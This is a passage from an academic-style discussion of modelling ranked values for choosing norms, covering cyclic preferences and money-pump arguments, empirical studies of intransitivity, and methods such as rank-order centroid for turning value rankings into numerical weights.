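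Asking again preserves the judgements a person gives consistently, but it can also change what they think. If people notice their values mainly when those values conflict, as Schwartz believes, the questions may prompt them to work out an order they didn't have before. In that case, the second answers may be more considered, but they don't measure the original opinion more accurately.

Repeating the questions until the cycle disappears is a poor way to check whether it was a slip, because even random answers to the three questions are free of cycles 75% of the time. A better approach is to mix all three questions with others, ask them several times, and count every answer. Someone with an underlying order and the 10% error rate would give circular answers in two rounds in a row less than 1% of the time. If the same cycle keeps returning, the builder should stop treating it as a slip.

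Answers without a cycle can mislead too, because a respondent may rank the values differently when asked again. Pokharel and colleagues therefore distinguish consistency within one round of questions from stability between rounds. A respondent who picked a new order at random for each round would never produce a cycle, even though the rankings would be unstable. Stable rankings can also come from circular answers, if the respondent repeats the same ones every round. In experiments with three language models, Llama's answers were always the most consistent within a round, but Qwen's rankings agreed most between rounds. Repeating the questions is therefore worthwhile even when the first answers pass every test of consistency.

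### Making priority depend on the situation

The person may also have had different situations in mind when answering each question. The legal philosopher Robert Alexy describes how the priority between conflicting constitutional principles can depend on the situation. In one of his examples, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court had to decide whether to allow the trial of a defendant whose life or health it would endanger. The right to life and bodily integrity conflicted with the need for a functioning criminal justice system. The court could not strike down either principle, and neither was a general exception to the other. According to Alexy, it decided which principle took precedence in the circumstances of the case. This conditional precedence allows the opposite priority in other circumstances, for instance if the danger to the defendant were slight.

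*Alexy and the German Model of Proportionality* explains that Alexy regards principles as requirements to achieve something as far as possible. In his theory, the harm allowed to one principle depends on how important it is to satisfy the other. The article argues that this theory does not accurately describe how the German court reasons. That is a serious objection to it as a description of constitutional law, but a builder can still use conditional precedence to model values.

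Suppose the regulator was thinking of routine travel when they put freedom above safety, of evacuating a terminal when they put safety above equality, and of whether passengers may pay to skip the border queue when they put equality above freedom. Attaching these conditions to the judgements keeps all three and removes the cycle, because no decision involves both routine travel and an evacuation, so the three judgements never apply together. If a passenger offers to pay to skip the queue on an ordinary day, only the first and third judgements apply, and they give equality ≻ freedom ≻ safety.

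The drawback is that the regulator no longer has a single ranking. Someone has to classify every decision before using the model, and many comparisons will be missing. For example, the regulator has said nothing about freedom in an evacuation.

Useful conditions describe circumstances that someone can recognise without knowing which value should rank higher. A builder could remove any cycle by restating the question for each pair as a condition, such as "freedom outranks safety when the choice is between freedom and safety", but this gives no guidance when a norm affects all three values. The builder can test conditions on new cases, for example by asking the regulator about another routine journey in which freedom conflicts with safety. If the regulator now puts safety first, routine travel was not the condition that mattered.

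## Whether cyclic preferences should be forbidden

Repairing a cycle always means overruling something the person said or attaching conditions to it, so a builder needs a reason to do it. Philosophers and economists have offered three main reasons. People with cyclic preferences can end up paying for nothing, the meaning of "better than" seems to rule out cycles, and a cycle can leave someone with no acceptable choice. Most of this debate is about options, such as jobs or policies, and only part of it applies to values.

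### Paying to go in a circle

*Outlines of a Formal Theory of Value, I* (Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes, 1955) describes a Mr S. choosing among three university jobs. He prefers a full professorship at $5,000 to an associate professorship at $5,500, because the higher rank outweighs a small difference in salary. For the same reason, he prefers the associate professorship to an assistant professorship at $6,000. But the $1,000 difference in salary between the first job and the last outweighs rank, so he prefers the assistant professorship to the full one. The head of department offers to move him from job to job for $25 a time, and Mr S. keeps paying.

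The same could happen to a regulator choosing among three airport policies: an open border, which serves freedom; bag searches, which serve safety; and a single queue for all passengers, which serves equality. Suppose the regulator starts with the open border, and a contractor charges a fee of 1 for each change of policy.

| Change | Preference that leads the regulator to accept | Total paid |
|---|---|---|
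| open border to single queue | single queue ≻ open border | 1 |
| single queue to bag searches | bag searches ≻ single queue | 2 |
| bag searches to open border | open border ≻ bag searches | 3 |

The regulator now has the original policy and is 3 worse off. This is a money pump, and it works only if the fee is too small to outweigh any of the three preferences. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, assumes that a strict preference always has some margin, so that a small enough fee exists. The fee can be a small loss of anything the agent cares about, including money.

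### Foresight and fixed plans

A regulator who knows about all three offers in advance can avoid the loss by reasoning backwards. They would accept the third offer if it came, so accepting the second would bring back the open border at a total cost of 3. They would rather keep the single queue at a cost of 1. They therefore accept the first offer and refuse the second, paying one fee for a policy they prefer to the one they had.

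Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, devised a sequence that defeats this strategy. In the airport example, the regulator again starts with the open border and knows what is coming:

1. The regulator can pay a small fee to keep the open border, which ends the offers.
2. If they refuse, they can switch to bag searches for free, which also ends the offers.
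3. If they refuse again, they can switch to the single queue for free or keep the open border.

At the third step, the regulator would choose the single queue. Refusing at the second step therefore leads to the single queue, and since they prefer bag searches to that, they would accept bag searches. Refusing at the first step therefore leads to bag searches, and since they prefer the open border even with the fee, they pay. Yet they could have kept the open border without paying by refusing all three offers.

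Earlier money pumps that allowed for foresight relied on the weak assumption that people would go on trusting their own rationality even after making an irrational choice. The newer sequence avoids this assumption because every choice that backward reasoning recommends ends the offers.

The regulator might still escape by deciding at the start to refuse everything and then sticking to the plan. Philosophers call this resolute choice, and Gustafsson distinguishes several versions. If the regulator sticks to the plan by changing their preferences, they have given up the cycle, as they should according to the argument. If they keep their preferences, at the third step they have to choose the open border while preferring the single queue, all things considered. They could also care about keeping to the plan for its own sake, but Gustafsson thinks having adopted a plan is no reason to follow it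 when the original reasons no longer apply.

This reply depends on the principle that only the outcomes still available matter to a choice. Someone who thinks that past commitments can matter in themselves will reject the principle, and the pump then does not work against them. An institution can also bind itself, for example with a law against changing border policy more than once in five years. Gustafsson answers that such a law adds an option that the original sequence lacked, and that an exploiter could put a price on it.

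That answer defends the argument as a test of rationality, which is all Gustafsson intends. He says explicitly that he is not trying to show that cyclic preferences are likely to do harm. For someone building a system, the practical threat is modest, because a program can easily include a rule against paying to return to an earlier policy. The drawback of this rule is that the regulator's final policy depends on where they started and on the order of the offers.

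Gustafsson thinks money pumps also show that gaps are irrational, which would count against partial orders. That argument is weaker, because someone with a gap can avoid the loss by sticking to their original choice, as in the earlier example of switching careers. The same habit does not help the regulator with a cycle, who strictly prefers to depart from the plan at the third step. A builder can therefore accept the money pump against cycles and still allow gaps.

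Davidson and colleagues apply a similar argument to intransitive ties. Someone who considers each item in a long series equal to the next should be willing to swap each one for the next, even if they think the last item is worse than the first. Luce's coffee drinker could lose a good cup of coffee this way. Here too the swaps are permissible but not required, so the case against intransitive ties is weaker than the case against strict cycles.

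### What "better than" means

Even if nobody could exploit the regulator, there might be something wrong with judging policy A better than B, B better than C, and C better than A. Broome's *Incommensurateness Is Vagueness* treats "better than" as the comparative of "good", just as "redder than" is the comparative of "red". He has argued elsewhere that comparatives are transitive because of what they mean. If one thing has more of a quality than a second, and the second has more than a third, then the first has more than the third.

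Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2022) offer some evidence from how people use language. It sounds contradictory to say that the soup is better than the salad and the salad is better than the dessert, but the soup isn't better than the dessert. This reaction does not seem to depend on any view about goodness. In an example they cite from Wheeler, someone told that John is "glofer" than Mary and Mary is "glofer" than Fred can tell that John is glofer than Fred without knowing what "glofer" means.

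Another invented word suggests that comparative grammar does not guarantee transitivity. Handfield's *Essentially Comparative Value does not Threaten Transitivity* calls one object "more ertnog" than another if it is at least two inches taller, or if their heights differ by less than two inches and it is heavier. Suppose objects A, B and C are 11, 12 and 13 inches tall and weigh 5, 4 and 3 pounds, respectively. A is more ertnog than B, and B is more ertnog than C, because in each pair the first object is heavier and only one inch shorter. But C is more ertnog than A, because it is two inches taller.

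A defender of Broome can reply that no quality of "ertnogness" comes in degrees, so the phrase only looks like a comparative. This seems right, but the dispute then becomes whether overall goodness is a single quality or a verdict people reach by combining several. The soup example suggests that English speakers treat overall goodness as a single quality. If so, someone who gives a cycle of "better than" judgements has made at least one mistake, but a builder can't tell from the meaning of the words which judgement is mistaken.

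The argument also doesn't apply to every survey question. Answers to "Which value matters more to you?" are comparative claims, so they shouldn't form a cycle. But "Which would you choose?" is about what a person would do, and three honest answers to it could form a cycle. A builder who finds a cycle should therefore check which question produced it.

### An option that nothing beats

Every finite set of options contains at least one that no other option in the set beats, which Sen calls maximal, if and only if strict preferences have no cycles. As in the list test, moving repeatedly from an option to a better one must eventually stop or go in a circle. Without cycles it must stop, and the option where it stops is maximal. If some options form a cycle, each of them loses to another, so the set of those options has no maximal option.

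Davidson and colleagues put more weight on this argument than on the $25 fees. They describe a choice as rational when no other option is preferred to the one chosen. Mr S. can't make such a choice, because he prefers some other option to each one. Voorhoeve (2013), in *Vaulting Intuition*, likewise thinks the force of the ban on cycles comes from the need to avoid "dead ends" in decision-making.

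One objection is that people with cyclic preferences could choose by a different rule. Gustafsson considers a rule that rejects an option only if some alternative is better than both that option and everything that option beats. In the airport example, this rule permits all three policies. If the regulator could also choose an open border with a pointless fee, the rule would reject that option, because the open border without the fee beats both that option and bag searches. So people with cyclic preferences can still rule out some bad choices.

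The rule is flawed because it allows the regulator to choose one policy while preferring another that is available. It also doesn't prevent exploitation if the regulator applies it afresh at every offer. By the third offer in the original pump, the open border without a fee is no longer available, so the rule doesn't stop the regulator from paying to get the open border back.

For someone building a model, this is probably the most useful of the three arguments because it doesn't depend on an exploiter. But it supports only a limited ban. If a ties with b, b ties with c and a is better than c, then nothing beats a or b, and the regulator can choose either. The argument therefore gives no reason to require that ties be transitive or that every pair be compared.

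### Duty, sacrifice and personal goals

Some philosophers think that sound moral judgements can form a cycle. Kamm (1985), in *Supererogation and Obligation*, considers duties, personal goals and supererogatory acts, which are good acts beyond what duty requires. Suppose a doctor has promised to work a hospital shift, could instead join a relief team after an earthquake, and would rather go on holiday. The doctor may miss the shift to join the relief team. The doctor may go on holiday instead of joining the relief team, since the relief work is optional. But the doctor may not miss the shift to go on holiday.

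If "may do x instead of y" means that x is at least as important as y, these judgements imply relief ⪰ shift and holiday ⪰ relief, but shift ≻ holiday. They violate transitivity and Suzumura consistency, but they don't form a cycle of strict preferences, because only the last judgement has to be strict.

The case can also be read as consistent, with the shift outranking the holiday and the relief work unrelated to both. If all three are possible, the doctor may then work the shift or join the relief team, but not go on holiday, which seems right. A partial order can represent this pattern, as described earlier, but a ranking can't.

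If the relief work is clearly better than the shift, and not just unrelated to it, then it is also better than the holiday in the same sense, even though the doctor may choose the holiday. The cycle appears only if one comparison is about what is best and another is about what is allowed. Kamm's example is therefore a stronger argument against inferring importance from permissions than against the ban on cycles.

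### Spectrum cases

Stuart Rachels and Larry Temkin have proposed more direct counterexamples, which build a cycle out of many small steps. In one, a person compares a year of ecstasy with two years of slightly less intense pleasure, then compares those two years with four years of slightly less intense pleasure still, and so on. Each step may seem an improvement because the pleasure lasts twice as long. After 25 steps, the pleasure lasts more than 33 million years but is very mild, and many people would rather have the year of ecstasy.

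Voorhoeve illustrates a version of Temkin's that involves many people, using three options:

- curing one young person of a terminal illness;
- saving 10,000 people from a considerable impairment;
- saving several billion people from a very slight impairment.

Suppose we can save one person's life, help 10,000 people, or prevent very slight impairments in billions. It may seem right to help the 10,000 rather than the one, and the billions rather than the 10,000, but also the one rather than the billions. In *Rethinking the Good*, Temkin (2014) argues that such cases challenge transitivity. He suggests that how good an outcome is may depend on what we compare it with.

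Voorhoeve gives some reasons to distrust the judgements. Psychological research indicates that people undervalue saving large numbers from harm, and Broome has similar doubts about intuitions involving huge numbers. In the only relevant survey Voorhoeve knows of, a minority of respondents held both views needed to produce the cycle.

Even if all the judgements are right, describing the options more precisely may remove the cycle. Suppose that a very slight impairment is too trivial to count when someone's life is at stake, but does count against a considerable impairment. Then preventing billions of slight impairments is one option when they count and a different option when they don't. The ranking now has no cycle. Preventing the slight impairments when they count is best, followed by helping the 10,000, then saving the one life, then preventing the slight impairments when they don't count.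 If all three groups need help, a life is at stake, so the slight impairments don't count and the right choice is to help the 10,000.

Such redescription needs limits. Gustafsson points out that if every change in the circumstances created a new option, any sequence of choices would look consistent and the ban on cycles would rule nothing out. He counts two descriptions as different options only if it is rational to care about the difference. It seems rational to care whether a claim is trivial compared with someone's death, so this difference seems to meet his condition.

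Temkin objects that redescribing the options gives up the main practical advantage of transitivity, the ability to compare two options without knowing what else is available. Voorhoeve concedes that decisions become more cumbersome but thinks the loss is tolerable. A builder's program then has to recompute its ranking of policies whenever the list of policies changes.

### Whether people's choices go in circles

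If many people had stable cyclic preferences, a model of their values that forbids cycles would be inaccurate. May (1954), in *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns*, asked 62 college students to choose between three imaginary marriage partners, two at a time. The first was very intelligent, plain and well off. The second was intelligent, very good-looking and poor, and the third was fairly intelligent, good-looking and rich. Each partner beat one of the others on two of the three qualities.

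Seventeen students, or 27%, gave circular answers. Random answers would be circular 25% of the time, with each direction equally likely. All 17 students' answers went in the direction that results from choosing whichever partner is better on more qualities, so the students were probably not answering at random.

The students who gave cyclic answers may not have had cyclic preferences, though. Suppose a student thinks about only one quality at a time, and each quality is equally likely to come to mind for each question. The student has a transitive order at every moment, but the probability that their answers form May's cycle is (2/3)³, or about 30%. The probability of the opposite cycle is only (1/3)³, or about 4%.

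Amos Tversky reduced this problem in a 1969 study by asking the same questions repeatedly. He used five gambles, from a 7/24 chance of winning $5.00 to an 11/24 chance of winning $4.00. He expected people to overlook the small difference in probability between neighbouring gambles and choose the larger prize, but to choose the better chance when comparing the first gamble with the last. He screened 18 students, selected eight who seemed likely to behave this way, and had them compare each pair 20 times. Six of the eight showed the predicted pattern.

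Later researchers disputed the analysis. In 1985, Iverson and Falmagne found that only one of the eight students violated transitivity more than chance could explain. Ranyard and Taylor write in *Intransitivity and transitivity of preferences* that early replications supported Tversky but more recent research has cast doubt on the evidence. *Risky decision making* (2016) reports that recent replication attempts did not find the pattern.

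Someone who chooses A over B, B over C and C over A most of the time does not necessarily have cyclic preferences. They might use different transitive orders on different occasions, as the earlier research on language models suggested. Any strict order of the three options agrees with either one or two of these judgements. If a person's choices come from a mixture of such orders, the proportions of choices for A over B, B over C and C over A must therefore add up to between 1 and 2. Michel Regenwetter and colleagues, who also wrote *Transitivity of preferences*, found that Tversky's data satisfy this condition.

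In the earlier example of a model facing dilemmas, the three proportions were 90%, 80% and 60%, which add up to 2.3. If these were the exact long-run rates, no mixture of strict orders could explain them, but with only ten dilemmas for each pair, the excess over 2 could easily be due to chance. A total between 1 and 2 doesn't prove transitivity either, since someone who switched evenly between a cycle and its reverse would score 1.5.

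Cycles seem to occur when researchers choose the options carefully. In *Predictably intransitive preferences*, Butler and Pogrebna (2018) designed lotteries that resemble a set of three dice in which the first usually beats the second, the second usually beats the third and the third usually beats the first. For some of these lotteries, a cycle was the most common pattern of preference, even after the researchers considered explanations that combine transitive preferences with random variation.

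The experiments by May, Tversky, and Butler and Pogrebna all used options with several attributes. They give a builder reason to expect occasional cycles among policies, but provide little evidence about whether people rank freedom, safety and equality in a cycle.

### From options to values

Nobody can trade freedom itself for safety, so a money pump against someone with cyclic values needs a rule that connects their values to their choices. One such rule is to choose, between two policies that each fully serve a different value, the policy that serves the more important value. Under this rule, the cyclic values freedom ≻ safety ≻ equality ≻ freedom produce the cycle of airport policies above, and the regulator can lose money.

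Gustafsson holds that whether someone is rational shouldn't depend on luck, so it doesn't matter how unlikely they are to meet an exploiter. But a money pump must at least be possible. In an example of Broome's that he discusses, someone prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, and Rome to mountaineering, but prefers mountaineering to staying at home because refusing to climb would be cowardly. If staying at home when the alternative is Rome is a different option from staying at home when the alternative is mountaineering, no single sequence of choices contains the whole cycle. Gustafsson replies that the cowardice is what matters, so one should describe the options by whether they involve it, and then look for a cycle.

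The same check applies to the earlier regulator who attached each judgement to a different situation. No exploiter can confront that regulator with all three judgements at once. But if the regulator can't name a difference worth caring about between the situations, the cycle remains.

Broome's argument applies more directly to values, because "more important than" is also a comparative. But it requires that values have an order of importance, which Chang doubts unless someone has stated a purpose. The argument about unbeaten options applies less well, because a regulator needs an unbeaten policy but not necessarily an unbeaten value.

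Another, more mundane reason to keep cycles out of a value system is that methods that need tiers or weights don't work with them. Under the 2023 formula of Serramia and colleagues, for example, if freedom were in a cycle, its weight would have to be larger than itself.

### Cyclic policies from values without a cycle

Banning cycles among values does not prevent cycles among policies. Suppose freedom, safety and equality tie, and three policies promote them to the following degrees.

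| Policy | Freedom | Safety | Equality |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Q | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| R | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

If the regulator always chooses the policy that more values favour, P beats Q on freedom and equality, Q beats R on freedom and safety, and R beats P on safety and equality. This gives P ≻ Q ≻ R ≻ P, although the value ranking contains no cycle. This is the voting paradox with values in place of voters. In *Sources of Transitivity*, Muñoz uses it to show that betterness can be cyclic even if each option's scores stay the same in every comparison.

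The three-offer pump works here too. The regulator starts with P and can end the sequence at the first offer by accepting a version of P that promotes freedom only to 0.9. This version still beats Q by two values to one, so the regulator accepts it and gives up some freedom for nothing. A fee in money might not have worked, because if money counted as a fourth criterion, P with a fee would only tie with Q, two to two.

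Muñoz does not defend the majority rule for values, because it ignores how large the differences are. A policy slightly better for safety and equality would beat one vastly better for freedom. Someone who knows only how the policies rank on each value may still find the rule natural. The rule can produce cycles only if there are at least three levels of promotion. If a policy either promotes a value or does not, the rule ranks policies by how many values they promote, so no cycle can arise.

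Additive weights give each policy a single total, and totals can't form a cycle. With equal weights, P, Q and R each score 1.5, so they tie.

Strict priority also avoids cycles. It compares two policies on the most important value and considers the next value only if they tie on the first. Suppose P beats Q and Q beats R, and consider the most important value on which any of the three policies differ. On that value, P is at least as good as Q, Q is at least as good as R, and at least one of the two is strictly better than the policy it beats. P is therefore better than R on that value, so P beats R. The regulator in the example would first have to break the ties between the values. If freedom came first, the order would be P ≻ Q ≻ R.

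Strict priority can produce cycles if small differences don't count. Suppose freedom comes first, but the regulator ignores differences in freedom of less than 0.2 and decides those cases by safety. Three new policies score 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3 for freedom and 0, 0.5 and 1 for safety. The second beats the first and the third beats the second, because they are safer and the differences in freedom are too small to count. But the first beats the third, because their difference in freedom is 0.2, which is large enough to count. Handfield's invented word has this structure, and Muñoz shows that it can also reproduce Temkin's spectrum cases.

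A builder can keep some tolerance for small differences by measuring each policy against a fixed level of freedom instead of against the other policies. If 0.4 counts as adequate, the first two policies are adequate and the third is not. Safety then decides between the first two, so the ranking is second ≻ first ≻ third, with no cycle. The drawback is that a policy scoring 0.39 for freedom would lose to one scoring 0.4, however much safer it was.

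## Turning a ranking into numerical weights

Many policies promote one value but set back another, and a ranking alone often can't settle whether the trade-off is worthwhile. Someone who ranks civility above timeliness would presumably accept a small delay for a large gain in civility. But the ranking doesn't show how much more civility matters to them, so it can't determine whether they would accept a large delay for a small gain. Numerical weights specify how much more it matters, but unless someone has asked the person about such trade-offs, the weights come from a formula rather than the person's own judgment.

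### The formula of 2023

Serramia and colleagues call the weight of a value its relevance and set two conditions for it. Tied values must have equal weights, and a more important value must have a larger weight than a less important one. Many functions meet both conditions. The one they offer as an example is the fixed formula described earlier, which for a tier t of tied values is

r(t) = 1 + Σ r(u), summing over all the tiers u below t.

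Every value in the tier gets the weight r(t), so the weights double from each tier to the next. A set of norms then has an alignment score:

score = Σ promotion(v, n) × r(v), summing over every norm n in the set and every value v.

A standard optimisation program looks for the set with the highest score among those that contain no conflicting or redundant norms.

The garbage example has two candidate obligations, a narrow one to clean up what is in one's way and a broad one to clean up everything one can see. A third candidate norm permits agents to kick the garbage aside. Kicking is quick but may spill the garbage or block someone else's path, so an obligation to kick would have a promotion of −1 for civility and 1 for timeliness. A permission gets a fraction, chosen by the decision-maker, of the corresponding obligation's promotion. Serramia and colleagues use 1 here, so the permission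 has the same promotion as the obligation.

The regulator can enact only one of the three norms, because the permission conflicts with both obligations and the broad obligation makes the narrow one redundant. When civility ranks first, the two obligations score 0.3 and 0, as before. The table adds the permission and applies the formula to a tie and to the reverse ranking.

| Norm | Promotion of civility | Promotion of timeliness | Score with civility first | Score with a tie | Score with timeliness first |
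|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow obligation | 0.4 | −0.5 | 0.3 | −0.1 | −0.6 |
| Broad obligation | 0.5 | −1 | 0 | −0.5 | −1.5 |
| Permission to kick | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |

Having no norm scores 0. The method therefore picks the narrow obligation if civility ranks first and the permission if timeliness ranks first. If the values tie, the permission is as good as no norm, and both obligations are worse.

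### Three decisions from one ranking

Suppose civility weighs w times as much as timeliness. Putting civility first requires only that w be greater than 1, and the formula's choice of 2 is one possibility among many. The three norms score

narrow obligation: 0.4w − 0.5,

broad obligation: 0.5w − 1,

permission to kick: 1 − w.

Compared with the narrow obligation, the broad one gains 0.1 of civility and loses 0.5 of timeliness, so it is better only if w is above 5. Below 5 the narrow obligation is better, but it scores more than 0 only if w is above 1.25. The best decision is therefore to enact nothing when w is between 1 and 1.25, the narrow obligation when w is between 1.25 and 5, and the broad obligation when w is above 5. Three regulators who agree on every promotion, and agree that civility matters more than timeliness, could each be right to make a different decision because they give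 w different values.

These thresholds also depend on how the builder measured promotion. If a stricter builder halved every promotion of civility, the broad obligation would need a w above 10. At the formula's weight of 2, the narrow obligation would score −0.1, and the regulator would do better to enact nothing. "Civility counts twice as much" has no definite meaning until someone defines full promotion of each value, as in the earlier example of francs and centimes.

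The score is summed over all norms, so the number of norms matters too. If freedom weighs 2 and safety 1, three compatible norms that each fully promote safety score 3 together, while a single norm that fully promotes freedom scores 2. The group had criticised the random utilities of 2018 for allowing this, and the 2023 score allows it as well. A regulator could even change the result by splitting one rule on bag scans into separate rules for hand luggage and hold luggage, which would count twice.

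### How ties and extra values change the weights

If freedom ≻ safety ≻ equality, the weights are 4, 2 and 1, so a norm that fully promotes freedom scores 4 and one that fully promotes both other values scores 3. If safety ties with equality, the weights are 2, 1 and 1, and both norms score 2. Freedom ranks above each of the other values in both cases, but it outweighs the two combined only when they are not tied.

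The effect is much larger with a long list. When ten values are ranked with no ties, the top value weighs 512 and the other nine together weigh 511. When the other nine all tie, the top value weighs 2 and the others together weigh 9.

This happens because the formula adds up the weights of tiers, so a tier of nine values adds no more to the sum than a tier of one. Adding up the weights of all the lower values instead would give 3, 1 and 1 in the small example, and freedom would again outweigh the other two together. The two versions give the same weights when no values are tied. The second version seems preferable for someone who wants the top value to outweigh all the others together, but a person who ranks freedom first may not have decided whether it should.

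Adding values can also change the choice among norms that don't affect them. Suppose the regulator adds privacy and comfort to the list, between civility and timeliness, and none of the three garbage norms affects either. The formula now gives timeliness a weight of 1 and civility a weight of 8. The narrow obligation scores 2.7 and the broad one 3, so the method switches to the broad obligation. Values added above civility or below timeliness would have left the ratio of civility's weight to timeliness's at 2 to 1. A builder who uses this formula should settle the list of values before looking at the norms.

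### Weights from decision analysis

Decision analysts, who help people choose between options scored on several criteria, have worked on the same problem since the 1970s. They call weights derived from limited information "surrogate weights". Danielson (2023), in *Surrogate Weight Research Directions in MCDA*, explains that analysts use them because people find it easier to rank criteria than to give them exact weights.

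The best-known method, rank-order centroid, takes the average of all the weights that fit the ranking. Suppose the weights of three values must add up to 1, and freedom ≻ safety ≻ equality. The possible weightings form a triangle. One corner gives all the weight to freedom, another splits it evenly between freedom and safety, and the last gives each value a third. The centre of the triangle is the average of its corners, so

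freedom = (1 + 1/2 + 1/3)/3 = 0.611,

safety = (0 + 1/2 + 1/3)/3 = 0.278,

equality = (0 + 0 + 1/3)/3 = 0.111.

With N values, the one in position i gets (1/i + 1/(i + 1) + … + 1/N)/N. *Trade-Offs for Ordinal Ranking Methods in Multi-criteria Decisions* (Danielson and Ekenberg, 2017) compares this method with several others. Rank-sum weights fall in equal steps, as in 3, 2, 1, and rank-reciprocal weights are proportional to 1, 1/2, 1/3. The sum-reciprocal method is a compromise between the two. The table scales all the weights to add up to 1.

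| Method | First of three values | Second | Third | First of ten values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 formula | 0.571 | 0.286 | 0.143 | 0.500 |
| Rank-order centroid | 0.611 | 0.278 | 0.111 | 0.293 |
| Rank sum | 0.500 | 0.333 | 0.167 | 0.182 |
| Rank reciprocal | 0.545 | 0.273 | 0.182 | 0.341 |
| Sum reciprocal | 0.522 | 0.304 | 0.174 | 0.237 |

The methods differ little for three values, but with ten the 2023 formula differs noticeably from the others, because it gives the top value half of the total weight however long the list is.

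Researchers usually test such methods by simulation. They invent a person's true weights, give the method only their order, and count how often it selects the option that ranks first under the true weights. In *Decision Quality Using Ranked Attribute Weights* (1996), Barron and Barrett found centroid weights more accurate than the other rank-based formulas they examined.

Danielson and Ekenberg show that the best method for turning a ranking into weights depends on how one simulates the true weights. One way is to imagine a person dividing 100 points among the criteria. Another is to imagine them scoring each criterion separately, with the scores then scaled to add up to 1. With 12 criteria and 12 options, centroid weights found the best option in 83.4% of cases under point division but only 73.4% under separate scoring. Sum-reciprocal weights found it in 80.2% and 81.7%. Centroid weights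 are by construction the average of the weights that point division produces, so their success there is unsurprising. Nobody knows which simulation fits real people better. Ignoring the ranking and weighting all criteria equally did far worse, at 45.7% and 58.7%, so a ranking carries a good deal of the information that a decision needs.

Lakmayer and Danielson (2025), in *Efficient Weight Ranking in Multi-Criteria Decision Support Systems*, tested a family of weights that includes the 2023 formula, though not by name. Each weight in the family is a fixed fraction of the one before. When the fraction is one half, the weights match the 2023 formula for any ranking without ties. With these weights, the best of three options came first in about 88% of cases with three criteria. With nine criteria and nine options, the success rate was 78.0% under point division, compared with 76.3% for the sum-reciprocal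 method. Under separate scoring, it was only 58.4%, compared with 83.6%. Fractions between 0.7 and 0.8 worked best overall, so halving the weight at every step looks too steep for long lists.

*An Empirical Comparison of Rank-Based Surrogate Weights in Additive Multiattribute Decision Analysis* supports the same conclusion with evidence from real people. It compares eight methods with a large sample of weights that analysts had obtained from decision-makers. Centroid weights did relatively poorly. The sum-reciprocal method came closest on average, and a fixed fraction of 0.716 did equally well on three of the four measures. With that fraction, the top value would no longer outweigh the next two together, because if it weighed 1, they would weigh 0.716 + 0.513 = 1.229.

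Weights for criteria in practical decisions may still be a poor guide to moral values, since someone who ranks human life above comfort may well think the difference enormous. But when no other information is available, the findings are a reason to prefer a default in which weights fall less steeply than halving at each rank.

Another advantage of the centroid method, as Barron and Barrett point out, is that it also works when the order is only partial. If freedom matters more than equality and safety is unrelated to both, the average of all the weights that fit this order is 1/2 for freedom, 1/3 for safety and 1/6 for equality. Safety gets an equal share, as it would if there were no ranking, whereas the 2018 method tended to lower its weight. If prosperity is added below equality, safety gets 1/4, again an equal share.

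The method distinguishes ties from missing comparisons. If freedom outranks the other two values, the weights are 0.667, 0.167 and 0.167 when those two tie, and 0.611, 0.194 and 0.194 when nobody has compared them. But the method still fills in missing comparisons. In the example with weights of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, safety falls between freedom and equality, although the regulator never placed it there.

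### An illustration with European survey data

Serramia and colleagues tried out their score on the 2017 European Values Study, a large survey of people's values. They used answers from Sweden, Albania and the Czech Republic to choose whether to permit or prohibit each of two practices, adoption by homosexual couples and divorce when justified. The two values considered were religion and permissiveness.

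Each country's ranking came from one survey question. Respondents who called religion important in their lives counted as ranking religion above permissiveness, and everyone else counted as ranking permissiveness first. The larger group determined the country's ranking. Serramia and colleagues used each group's share of respondents as the weight instead of applying their formula, so religion weighs 0.31 in Sweden, where 31% of respondents called it important.

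The judgements of the actions, on a scale from −1 to 1, came from two more questions: whether homosexual couples are as good parents as other couples, and whether divorce can be justified. For each action, the religious group's average answer became the judgement for religion, and the other group's average answer became the judgement for permissiveness. In the table, a positive score favours permitting the action, and prohibiting it has the same score with the opposite sign.

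| Country | Weight of religion | Weight of permissiveness | Score for permitting adoption | Score for permitting divorce | Norms chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.70 | Permit both |
| Albania | 0.72 | 0.28 | −0.62 | −0.29 | Prohibit both |
| Czech Republic | 0.22 | 0.78 | 0.07 | 0.25 | Permit both |

The ranking has little influence on these results. Both groups leaned towards permitting both actions in Sweden and against permitting them in Albania, so any positive weights would lead to the same norms. The same is true of divorce in the Czech Republic. The groups disagree only on Czech adoption, where the average is −0.09 among the religious and 0.12 among the rest. Adoption would still be permitted there unless religion weighed more than 4/3 as much as permissiveness, which could happen only if the ranking were reversed.

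Serramia and colleagues stress that societies can interpret the same value differently. Swedes and Czechs rank the two values the same way, but the religious group's average on adoption was 0.44 in Sweden. The example is better evidence of differing interpretations than of the ranking's importance.

The choice of weights causes a further problem. Weighting each group's average answer by its share of respondents and adding the results gives the average answer of all respondents. Apart from rounding and missing answers, Sweden's 0.56 is therefore the average Swedish answer to the question about parents, which a legislator could have calculated without using religion, permissiveness or a ranking. Weights of 2 and 1 from the formula would have made the weighted averages depend on the ranking, although they lead to the same norms in all three countries.

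The survey questions are also indirect. A person can find religion unimportant without caring about permissiveness, and an opinion about who makes a good parent differs from an opinion about adoption law. Serramia and colleagues present the exercise only as an illustration and say that the method would still work if these assumptions changed. They also acknowledge the more general limitation that the approach is utilitarian and depends on quantifying how good a norm is for a value.

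### Checking the decision against other weights

People often feel that an order of importance is too vague to justify confidence in the final result, according to *A Robustness Study of State-of-the-Art Surrogate Weights*. A builder can address this worry by checking which decisions stay the same under every weighting that fits the ranking. *Ranking with Partial Information* derives conditions under which incomplete knowledge of the weights is enough to order two options, and applies them to materials for containing nuclear waste.

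When the weights must follow a ranking without ties, a few comparisons are enough to check whether one option scores at least as high as another under all possible weights. The score is a weighted sum, so an option that scores at least as high at each corner of the region of possible weights also does so everywhere inside it. For three values, this means comparing how much the options promote the top value, then their totals for the top two values, then their totals for all three. If one option is at least as high in every comparison, the ranking alone justifies preferring it.

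When civility ranks above timeliness, the regulator compares options on their civility score and their total score. The narrow obligation scores lower than the broad one on civility (0.4 against 0.5) but higher in total (−0.1 against −0.5), so the ranking doesn't decide between them. The permission to kick scores −1 on civility and 0 in total, while having no norm scores 0 on both. The permission can therefore never beat having no norm, so the regulator can drop it without choosing any weights.

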